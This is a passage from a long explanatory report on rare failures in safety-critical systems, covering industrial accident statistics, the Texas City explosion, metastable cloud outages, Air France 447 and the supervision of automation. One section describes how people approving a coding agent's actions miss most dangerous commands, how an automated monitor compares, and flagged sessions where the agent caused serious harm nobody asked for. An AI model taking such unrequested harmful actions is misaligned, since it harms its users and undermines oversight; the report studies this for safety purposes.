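| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more deaths and more incidents of every kind, which explains much of the first column. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but incidents in which nobody was hurt still did. About three-quarters of these were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. A rockfall in an empty tunnel can have the same cause as one that kills a miner, so Heinrich's reasoning works well here.

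Again allowing for size, mines whose injuries led to more than 100 lost or restricted workdays in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had no such days. Mines with 1 to 16 such days had no higher odds than those with none.

Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing lesser incidents should reduce deaths, though by an unknown amount. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which applies the mine data to safety practice, also finds that lesser incidents can predict deaths. But this doesn't show that preventing lesser incidents would prevent deaths. A mine may have many incidents of every kind because its managers are careless, and better gloves could reduce minor injuries without making the managers more careful. Yorio and Moore did not test whether the incidents and deaths had common causes.

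Airline records seem to contradict the accident triangle. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (correlation −0.10), and the negative correlation was stronger for serious non-fatal accidents (−0.34). Barnett and Wang also note that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

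Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety. This may be too strong, because they also found that the differences in death risk between airlines could be due to chance. From 1987 to 1996, passengers on USAir faced about five times the death risk of those on the other large airlines, but in the previous decade they had faced about a fifth of it. If death rates are mostly due to luck, they will not correlate strongly with anything, even if fatal and non-fatal accidents share causes. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to pass an ordinary significance test.

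In *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998), Saloniemi and Oksanen found that reported accidents and deaths in Finnish construction moved in opposite directions. Yorio and Moore cite this study as evidence that accidents and deaths have distinct causes, but they also cite Wright and van der Schaaf's study of British railways as evidence that near misses and accidents have similar causes. The Finnish result doesn't show that preventing accidents caused more deaths, and it may also partly reflect reporting, since a site can leave a sprained wrist out of its records far more easily than a death.

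### Looking for accidents that could have killed

The causes of deaths and minor injuries probably overlap in part. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* (2015) reports that transport played a part in 40.3% of deaths, but in only 8.7% of injuries that caused temporary disability and 4.6% of those that caused none. A company that concentrated on its most common injuries would therefore do little about a leading cause of death. However, "failure to secure or prevent" was the most common unsafe act for deaths and both kinds of injury. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because the category covers everything from starting machinery without precautions to leaving out warning signs.

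Many safety specialists now track serious injuries and fatalities (SIF) separately, and classify incidents by the harm they could have done as well as the harm they did. Under this approach, a crane load that lands beside a worker is treated as more serious than a twisted ankle, although only the ankle counts toward the injury rate. This keeps Heinrich's useful idea that lesser incidents can warn of deaths, without assuming that every minor injury does. The weakness of the approach is that someone has to judge how much harm an incident could plausibly have done.

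### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board published its final report two years later. Operators restarting a processing unit had pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed about 2.4 metres, and a separate high-level alarm had failed.

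The liquid overflowed into a disposal system from the 1950s. BP had never connected this system to a flare that could burn the liquid off safely, so the liquid escaped into the open air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the disposal drum.

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". A contractor had died in a fall that May, and two workers died of burns in September, but the official rate left out deaths. Across the company, recordable injuries fell from 2,596 in 1999 to 1,513 in 2004, according to BP's *Health & Safety Data homepage*, although the figures before 2003 also include illnesses.

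Meanwhile, the process equipment was getting worse. Total maintenance spending at the refinery had fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By then, the refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, a measure of how often its equipment was fit to run.

Managers had little financial reason to respond, because the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus formula in 2003–04. The formula had previously included the completion of process safety tasks. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager noted that it had fallen since BP dropped the measure. The site's behavioural safety programme collected 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004, but these typically did not cover the process equipment.

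BP's senior refining managers considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved, according to one of them. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker also found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the explosion to budget cuts, poor maintenance and weak oversight. The low injury rate did harm mainly by reassuring people who could have intervened. The case doesn't show that preventing minor injuries caused the explosion, since preventing slips on the stairs doesn't make flammable liquid build up in a tower.

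The leaks were the small failures most closely related to the explosion, and they were becoming more common. Managers would have had a useful warning if they had applied Heinrich's reasoning to leaks instead of injuries. An internal study in 2002 did apply it to leaks, and warned of a possible major incident because there had been more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001.

The confusion between injury rates and explosion risk continued after the Texas City explosion. When the United Steelworkers union surveyed 51 refineries, 90% reported at least one hazardous condition like those at Texas City. According to Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, an adviser at the American Petroleum Institute replied that refineries had only 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Refineries did have a low injury rate, but that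 rate doesn't measure how likely a refinery is to explode.

### How injury targets hide warnings

People can meet a target for low injury counts by hiding injuries. If a whole crew loses its bonus over one recorded injury, a worker with a cut hand has a reason to treat it at home, and a supervisor has a reason not to ask. The count falls, but the hazard that caused the injury remains and the company learns nothing about it.

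At Texas City, the refinery's 2005 business plan warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The refinery's head had responded to accidents in 2004 partly by punishing more people for breaking rules, and employees told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt. The CSB does not estimate how many injuries went unreported, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

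Warnings about the equipment also went unreported. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge during more than three-quarters of start-ups. In nearly half of them, it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these episodes, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. The same disposal system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, and the site investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

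### Reporting near misses

Near-miss reporting is meant to preserve the information that a small failure provides while preventing the harm. An automatic shut-off, which the tower did not have, could have stopped the flow whenever the liquid rose too high. But unless someone recorded how often it activated, managers might never have learned that crews were overfilling the tower at most start-ups and that the refinery was depending on the shut-off.

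Such a system needs people who are willing to report their own mistakes. The CSB, drawing on the work of the accident researcher James Reason, recommends protecting those who report and punishing only reckless or otherwise outrageous conduct. People also stop reporting if nothing happens afterwards. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the follow-up actions from its investigations of process incidents.

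The number of reported near misses is a poor target, because it rises when reporting improves as well as when a plant becomes more dangerous. Better reporting may partly explain why reported airline incidents doubled while flying became safer. A company that rewards low numbers discourages reporting, but it may collect many trivial reports if it rewards high numbers instead.

Reports also become rarer as real failures do. Baker's panel, officially the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), warns that a long time without a process accident can make people complacent, until they "forget to be afraid". The CSB therefore recommends also tracking measures that don't depend on failures, such as whether crews inspect equipment on time. These can reveal declining safety even in a year without a leak or injury.

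## Retries and caches in cloud computing

In cloud computing, large online services run on thousands of shared computers in data centres. With so many machines, something is nearly always failing, and software hides most of these failures from users. A program that gets no answer to a request within a set time sends the request again, which is called a retry. A cache keeps copies of earlier answers, so many requests don't need to reach the database. If a machine breaks, its work moves to a spare.

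Retries and caches work very well against isolated faults. Suppose one attempt in 100 fails, independently of the others, and programs send each request up to three times. All three attempts will fail for only one request in a million, and retries will add about 1% to the load. But when a service is slow because it is overloaded, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first, and it adds to the load.

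### How a short stall becomes a long outage

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an outage that continues after its trigger has gone. Before the trigger, the service is in a vulnerable state, where it can handle its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. The trigger then overloads the service, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it overloaded. Engineers already knew many such outages by names like "retry storm" and "death spiral". Brooker (2021) objects that the paper overstates its novelty, since similar problems are well known in control systems and health care.

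Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. Programs wait one second for an answer before retrying, and the service stalls for two seconds.

Without retries, 160 requests would be waiting when the service resumed. It can handle 20 more per second than arrive, so it would clear the backlog in eight seconds. With retries, 240 are waiting, because programs have already resent the requests from the first second. A new request now has to wait 2.4 seconds, so it times out, and so do its two retries. The service then receives 240 requests a second and falls further behind, although users still send only 80. It works at full speed, but on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

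Reducing user traffic to 50 requests a second would not end the outage, because each request would be sent three times, making 150 a second. Traffic has to fall below a third of capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a service always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. The table applies this rule to different retry limits.

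| Most times a program sends each request | Requests that fail on an ordinary day | Requests per second if every attempt times out | User requests per second below which the service always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 240 | 33 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 400 | 20 |

Each extra retry makes ordinary failures a hundred times rarer, but the service needs more idle capacity to be sure of recovering.

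Above the safe level, a small difference in the trigger can determine whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a database at about 6,200 requests a second, with up to four retries per request, and temporarily cut its main server's processing power. The database recovered from a 78% cut lasting ten seconds. After an 80% cut of the same length, it never recovered, and successful requests fell by about 90%. It recovered from an 80% cut when the cut lasted nine seconds or when traffic was 30% lower.

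### When the cache is suddenly empty

Suppose a database can handle 100 requests a second. Users send 800, but a cache answers 90% of them, so only 80 reach the database. If someone restarts the cache and it loses its contents, all 800 go to the database, eight times what it can handle.

The cache may then stay empty. In a common design, the application queries the database for anything missing from the cache, then caches the result. An overloaded database responds too late, so the application has nothing to store. The load on the database has risen tenfold without any retries. It would rise a hundredfold with a cache that normally handles 99% of requests.

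On an ordinary day, the database seems to have 20% of its capacity to spare, and its workload doesn't show how much it depends on the cache. Spare machines can hide a similar dependence. Two machines can each run at 60% of capacity without trouble, but if one fails, the other has to handle 120% of its capacity.

A more effective cache isn't necessarily more dangerous. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a service whose cache answered about 95% of requests was less vulnerable than one whose cache answered about 80% at the same level of traffic. Users of the first service asked for the same few items more often, so its cache was easier to refill. But the better cache also let that service carry more traffic, and the service was vulnerable over a much wider range of traffic levels.

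Much of the danger therefore comes from using the saved capacity to serve more users. Carlson and Doyle's forester similarly relies on firebreaks to plant a denser forest. Unlike a suppressed fire, a successful retry leaves nothing behind to feed a later failure, so metastable failures resemble highly optimized tolerance (HOT) more than the sandpile.

### Twenty-two outages

Huang and colleagues looked for metastable failures in public incident reports, more than 600 of them according to Huang (2022). They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. About 45% of the triggers in the public cases were engineers' mistakes or hidden software bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in traffic. Nearly half had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the outages. Others continued because handling errors took a lot of computing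 resources, or because queues kept growing.

The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM in 2021 lasted more than three days. In over half the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by refusing some requests.

Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade, a much larger share than the 21 cases in 600 reports. This suggests that they are especially common among the worst outages, but the comparison is rough because many reports lacked detail and some of the 21 cases are only plausible. The survey shows that retries and caches can prolong a large outage. It cannot show that they make large outages more frequent overall, because it has no comparison group of services without them.

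Some repairs made the next outage worse. After an outage at Spotify in April 2013, engineers made the software record more detail about failed requests to help them understand the problem. In June, the extra recording made each retry use more computing resources and added to another overload.

An AWS case is less clear. In 2014, storage servers for its SimpleDB database stopped serving data after several failed attempts to contact an overloaded service. Engineers decided to have the servers keep retrying instead. The following year, endless retries sustained an outage of DynamoDB, another AWS database, but Huang and colleagues don't establish that the 2014 decision was to blame.

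*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that overload is a symptom of an underlying fault, in which each part of a system reacts to a shock in a way that would steady that part on its own but upsets another. For example, retrying helps a program get its answer, but the retries fill the server's queue, and the server wastes time on duplicates of requests it has already answered. The paper also examines a failure at a gaming platform that didn't look like overload, in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Neither Farahbakhsh and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured the pattern in groups of AI agents that call one another, though agents that resend unanswered requests could amplify load in the same way.

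### Amazon's outage in October 2025

A fault at AWS late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, disrupted services for about 14 and a half hours. The tracking service DownDetector received more than 17 million reports of problems, involving 3,500 organisations (Goodin, 2025, *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*).

In the first failure, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB because its network addresses were missing from DNS, the internet's directory of names. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program keep those addresses up to date, so that one can fail without harm. One copy fell far behind and installed an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists. The second copy then deleted the list that was now in use. Overload did not sustain this failure, so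 it was not metastable, and customers could connect again within about 15 minutes of engineers restoring the addresses.

Protective measures still contributed to the incident. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five, including the extra copies of the program and a feature for returning quickly to an earlier list. In the talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explains that the slow copy fell behind because it had to wait and retry several times in a row. Howard's team later found that the original design was sound but that the running software had gradually diverged from it.

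The failure that followed in EC2, which rents out virtual computers, fits the metastable pattern closely. A management system has to check every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and the checks depend on DynamoDB. Leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down. When it returned at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, which created more work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The trigger was gone, but the system made no progress until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of its machines at 4:14. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

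Two later problems fit less well. The system that sends network settings to new virtual computers built up a large backlog, but AWS doesn't describe a loop that sustained it. Automatic health checks also tested new computers before their settings had arrived. The checks kept failing and then passing, so working machines were repeatedly removed from service and put back. This overloaded the health-check system, which then removed still more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36, about an hour before settings were arriving on time again, so it isn't clear whether the problem would have outlasted its trigger.

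In *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), Aleksey Charapko, a co-author of the 2021 and 2022 papers, said it would be no surprise if metastable failure was partly to blame for the outage. Charapko also advised people not to keep checking failed apps, since this adds load during recovery.

### Keeping most of the benefit

In the example with 80 requests a second, allowing two retries prevents about 25 million failed requests a year. A ten-hour outage in which every request fails causes about 2.9 million. If every failed request did equal harm, retries would have to cause nearly nine such outages a year to cancel their benefit. But someone who sees a single error can usually try again, whereas a long outage may stop people working. If each failure during an outage did 100 times as much harm, one such outage every 11 years would cancel the benefit.

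Operators can avoid much of this trade-off by limiting total retries as well as retries per request. Suppose retries may add no more than 10% to traffic. That is ample for ordinary faults, since retrying them adds only about 1%. After a stall, the service would receive at most 88 requests a second, which is below its capacity, so the backlog would clear in about 14 seconds.

Having the server handle original requests before retries also helps. In the example, it could then keep up with all 80 new requests a second and use its remaining capacity for retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer this to making programs wait longer and longer between retries, which eliminated the metastable failure in their simulation but made answers slower.

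Load shedding means turning away work that a service can't finish in time. If the service in the example immediately rejected 140 of the 240 requests and answered the other 100 on time, fewer requests would need a second or third attempt. Demand would drop to about 154 in the next round of attempts, then 118, then 94, which the service can handle. This assumes that rejecting a request takes almost no work. After a cache is lost, operators can admit only as many requests as the database can answer until the cache refills.

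Another option is to keep traffic so low that the service is never vulnerable. With two retries, that would leave two-thirds of its capacity idle. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) points out that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

AWS is adopting limits of this kind. It plans to slow incoming work in part of EC2 when queues grow. It also plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove after failed health checks.

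### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing small failures, for example by switching off a server or slowing a database, to see how the rest of the system responds. Unlike triggering small avalanches in a sandpile, which removes sand, fault injection only provides information. That information is valuable because retries and caches otherwise hide how much a service depends on them.

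A related test exposed the metastable failure at Twitter. Engineers sent a service extra traffic on a busy day, and its queue grew. The longer queue made the service spend more time clearing unused data from memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Reducing traffic to its earlier level did not help, and engineers had to restart the service. They caught the problem well before it became a serious outage. When similar incidents occurred, they added memory and servers to make the system less vulnerable.

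Practice helped AWS less in its October 2025 outage. Howard says the DynamoDB team had rehearsed situations in which address updates stopped, but many of its recovery tools relied on the program that broke. AWS also had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse in EC2, and is now adding tests of that recovery.

Neither case shows whether deliberate testing reduces the number of large outages. To find out, someone would have to compare outage rates over many years between similar services that do and don't use it.

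A test can also miss a failure by a narrow margin. If Huang and colleagues had tried only the 78% cut in processing power, their database would have looked safe. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using simulations and mathematical models of queues to predict the conditions under which a service is vulnerable, so that engineers could concentrate their tests there.

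## Human supervisors of automation that seldom fails

Many automated systems rely on someone to watch them and take over in an emergency. As the machine fails less often, that person may watch less closely, get out of practice and give the machine more work, so each remaining failure can do more harm. It is also harder to test how a person will cope with a rare failure than to test a cloud service, where engineers can switch off a server and see what happens.

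### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, usually watching for faults and stepping in when the automatic controls can't handle a situation.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people don't closely check equipment that has worked well for a long time.

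Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, without knowing whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do so in an emergency.

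Automatic controls can also hide a fault while it grows. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until the leak is too large to correct. The hidden fault builds up, as fuel does in a forest. Supervisors' loss of attention and skill is closer to highly optimized tolerance (HOT), because protection against rare failures weakens as common ones disappear.

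Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She argued from research on attention, memory and skill, and her paper doesn't compare accident rates before and after automation.

### Missing what rarely appears

In a 2005 experiment on how rarity affects attention, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for targets. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, the fourfold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites. But the total number of misses per 1,000 images would fall from 35 to 3 at those rates, because there were far fewer targets to miss.

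Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

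Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Knowing that the session was a study may also have made them more careful.

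Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, which affects the choice of remedy. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often answer too quickly, and catch many of their misses if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

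Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with occasional test images followed by feedback, but the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in the tests. This is a serious limitation for people who supervise machines, because a trainer can rehearse only the faults that someone has thought of.

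### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and then the automatic engine control disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over from the automation at 35,000 feet.

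| Task | Who normally did it | Who had to do it after the fault | What the copilots had practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying level at the right speed | Autopilot and automatic engine control | Copilots, by hand | No training in manual flying at high altitude |
| Avoiding a stall | Flight computers | Copilots, with a warning sound | A few simulator exercises at low altitude, when they expected the warning |
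| Dealing with false speed readings | Seldom needed | Copilots, by recognising the problem and choosing the procedure | A simulator exercise months earlier, without the stream of error messages |

The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft would have stayed nearly level without any nose-up or nose-down input. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

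The investigators suggest that the copilot may have shared a common belief that this kind of aircraft could not stall. That was true as long as the computers' protection was working. His flight hours were also a poor measure of his practice at flying manually. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but the investigators refer to "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude".

Poor design contributed too. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed. Guidance bars on the display disappeared and returned, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, so lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again.

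Crews on earlier flights had also lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. They often doubted the stall warning and did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre, but none strayed far from their flight path. Because those flights ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought the procedure was enough to control the risk. The accident fits Bainbridge's account closely, but it doesn't show that automation made flying more dangerous overall. The investigators did not estimate how many crashes autopilots and stall protection had prevented.

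### Approving the work of AI agents

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but now step in only when something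 needs redirecting.

That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because someone who approves every action can object without interrupting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruptions are evidence that people are watching, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

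People also supervised difficult work less. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of unsupervised stretches of work nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Some of this trust was justified, since the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

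Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers supervised poorly from the start and got worse with repetition. They missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on and 95% later, so the decline let through only about 14% more. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions, though the plans may also be wrong more often.

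The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users in August 2026.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so some of the difference could come from the mix of sessions flagged in each group.

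If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Users who seldom review commands any more then have to review them in the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless cars sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. This works well if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of the cars needed help at once.

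According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a check. On the day of the San Francisco power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. The surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

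Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every 200 minutes, and ten people can each answer one request a minute. Five requests arrive per minute, half of what the staff can handle. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every 20 minutes, about 50 requests a minute arrive at first, and after 20 minutes about half the fleet is waiting. Unlike a retry storm, this overload limits itself because stopped cars make no new requests, but the queue stops growing only when about 800 cars are stuck.

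Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the outage, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should prevent the same backlog from recurring, but it also leaves the staff with fewer and less familiar requests.

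The outage has to be weighed against the cars' ordinary record. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rare failures would cancel that benefit only if they caused as much harm as the avoided crashes would have, and Waymo's account of the power cut describes traffic jams, not crashes. The record is less informative about disasters that haven't happened yet. An event that has never occurred in 270 million miles could still happen as often as about once every 90 million miles.

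### How much supervision a better machine can replace

Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 do harm. If engineers reduce the failures to 10 a year, no more than 10 can do harm, even if the supervisor stops watching. In general, if the supervisor used to catch a share c of failures and now catches none, fewer failures will do harm as long as the total number falls by a factor of more than 1/(1 − c).

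| Share of failures the supervisor caught | How many times rarer failures must become to make up for losing the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in the coding experiment | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A modest improvement can therefore make up for losing a poor supervisor, but almost no improvement can make up for losing an excellent one. Pilots are probably near the bottom of the table, because the earlier crews who lost their speed readings kept control of their aircraft.

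The calculation assumes that the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones and that people don't hand over more work. The remaining failures may be worse if they occur in cases that designers couldn't automate, or if many machines fail together. If an agent becomes ten times more reliable per task but its users give it twenty times as many tasks, it will fail twice as often, much as building behind a levee can cancel the benefit of fewer floods. But the users also get twenty times as much work done, so they may still be better off.

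Whether a system can stop safely when nobody can take over also matters. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A coding agent can wait for an answer, and a driverless car can usually pull over, though hundreds doing so at once will block traffic. An airliner at 35,000 feet has to keep flying, so the French investigators recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

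## What the two theories predict for patched AI models, and tests on image classifiers

A patch is a change meant to fix a fault that someone has already observed in an AI model. For example, when users report that a model gets a certain kind of question wrong, its developers can train it on corrected examples, change its training data or add a filter. Most patches deal with common faults, because those are the ones people notice. Whether patching makes rare faults more dangerous depends on how people use the model afterwards and on whether the patch weakens the model elsewhere.

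### What each theory needs

Self-organized criticality (SOC) applies only if something pushes the system back towards its limit after each patch, as growing demand does in the simulated power grid. Retraining alone doesn't do this, because a corrected error leaves nothing behind that could contribute to a later one. But users may do it by giving the model more tasks, or harder ones, once it makes fewer mistakes.

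Suppose they add tasks until they see T minor errors a year, the most they will put up with. If each task has a probability m of a minor error and g of a serious one, they hand over T/m tasks a year, so the yearly number of serious failures is

T × g/m.

With T = 100, m = 1 in 1,000 and g = 1 in a million, a serious failure happens once every ten years. If a patch cuts m tenfold and leaves g unchanged, the workload grows tenfold and a serious failure happens once a year. If the patch cuts both tenfold, serious failures become rarer at first, but return to one every ten years once the workload has grown tenfold. Keeping them rarer requires either limiting the workload, the equivalent of taking sand off the pile, or finding a patch that reduces serious failures by a larger factor than minor ones.

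Besides this feedback, SOC requires failures to spread, for example when one AI agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. If they don't spread, the extra tasks only add exposure, like new houses behind a levee.

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) applies only when protection is limited and aimed at observed faults. In an AI model, the limit might be its capacity (roughly, the number of parameters that training can adjust), the amount of training, or the developers' attention. As in the resource model, a patch makes rare faults worse if it takes protection away from them, but not if it adds protection.

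SOC predicts that serious failures will return as the patched model's workload grows, even if the model is no worse at any task. HOT predicts that the failure rate per task depends on where the developers put the protection, and that they can design the model to have fewer rare faults.

Tests on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, can check only the HOT forecast. Researchers use a fixed set of pictures, so the workload can't grow. The errors are also independent, since misreading one picture doesn't make a classifier more likely to misread the next. The tests can measure how often a classifier fails on a rare kind of picture, but not how large a failure becomes, so they cannot reveal a heavy tail in failure sizes.

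### Three things a patch can do to a rare fault

Suppose an unpatched model makes 100 common errors and 10 rare ones on a test, and a patch cuts the common errors to 20. The number of rare errors can then fall, stay the same or rise.

| Rare errors after the patch | Their share of all errors (9% before) | What the patch did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | Nothing to the rare fault, which was always there |
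| 15 | 43% | Made the rare fault worse |
| 5 | 20% | Made the rare fault better |

Rare errors become a larger share of all errors in every case, even when the patch halves their number. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to test an unpatched model on the same pictures.

### Removing one misleading cue

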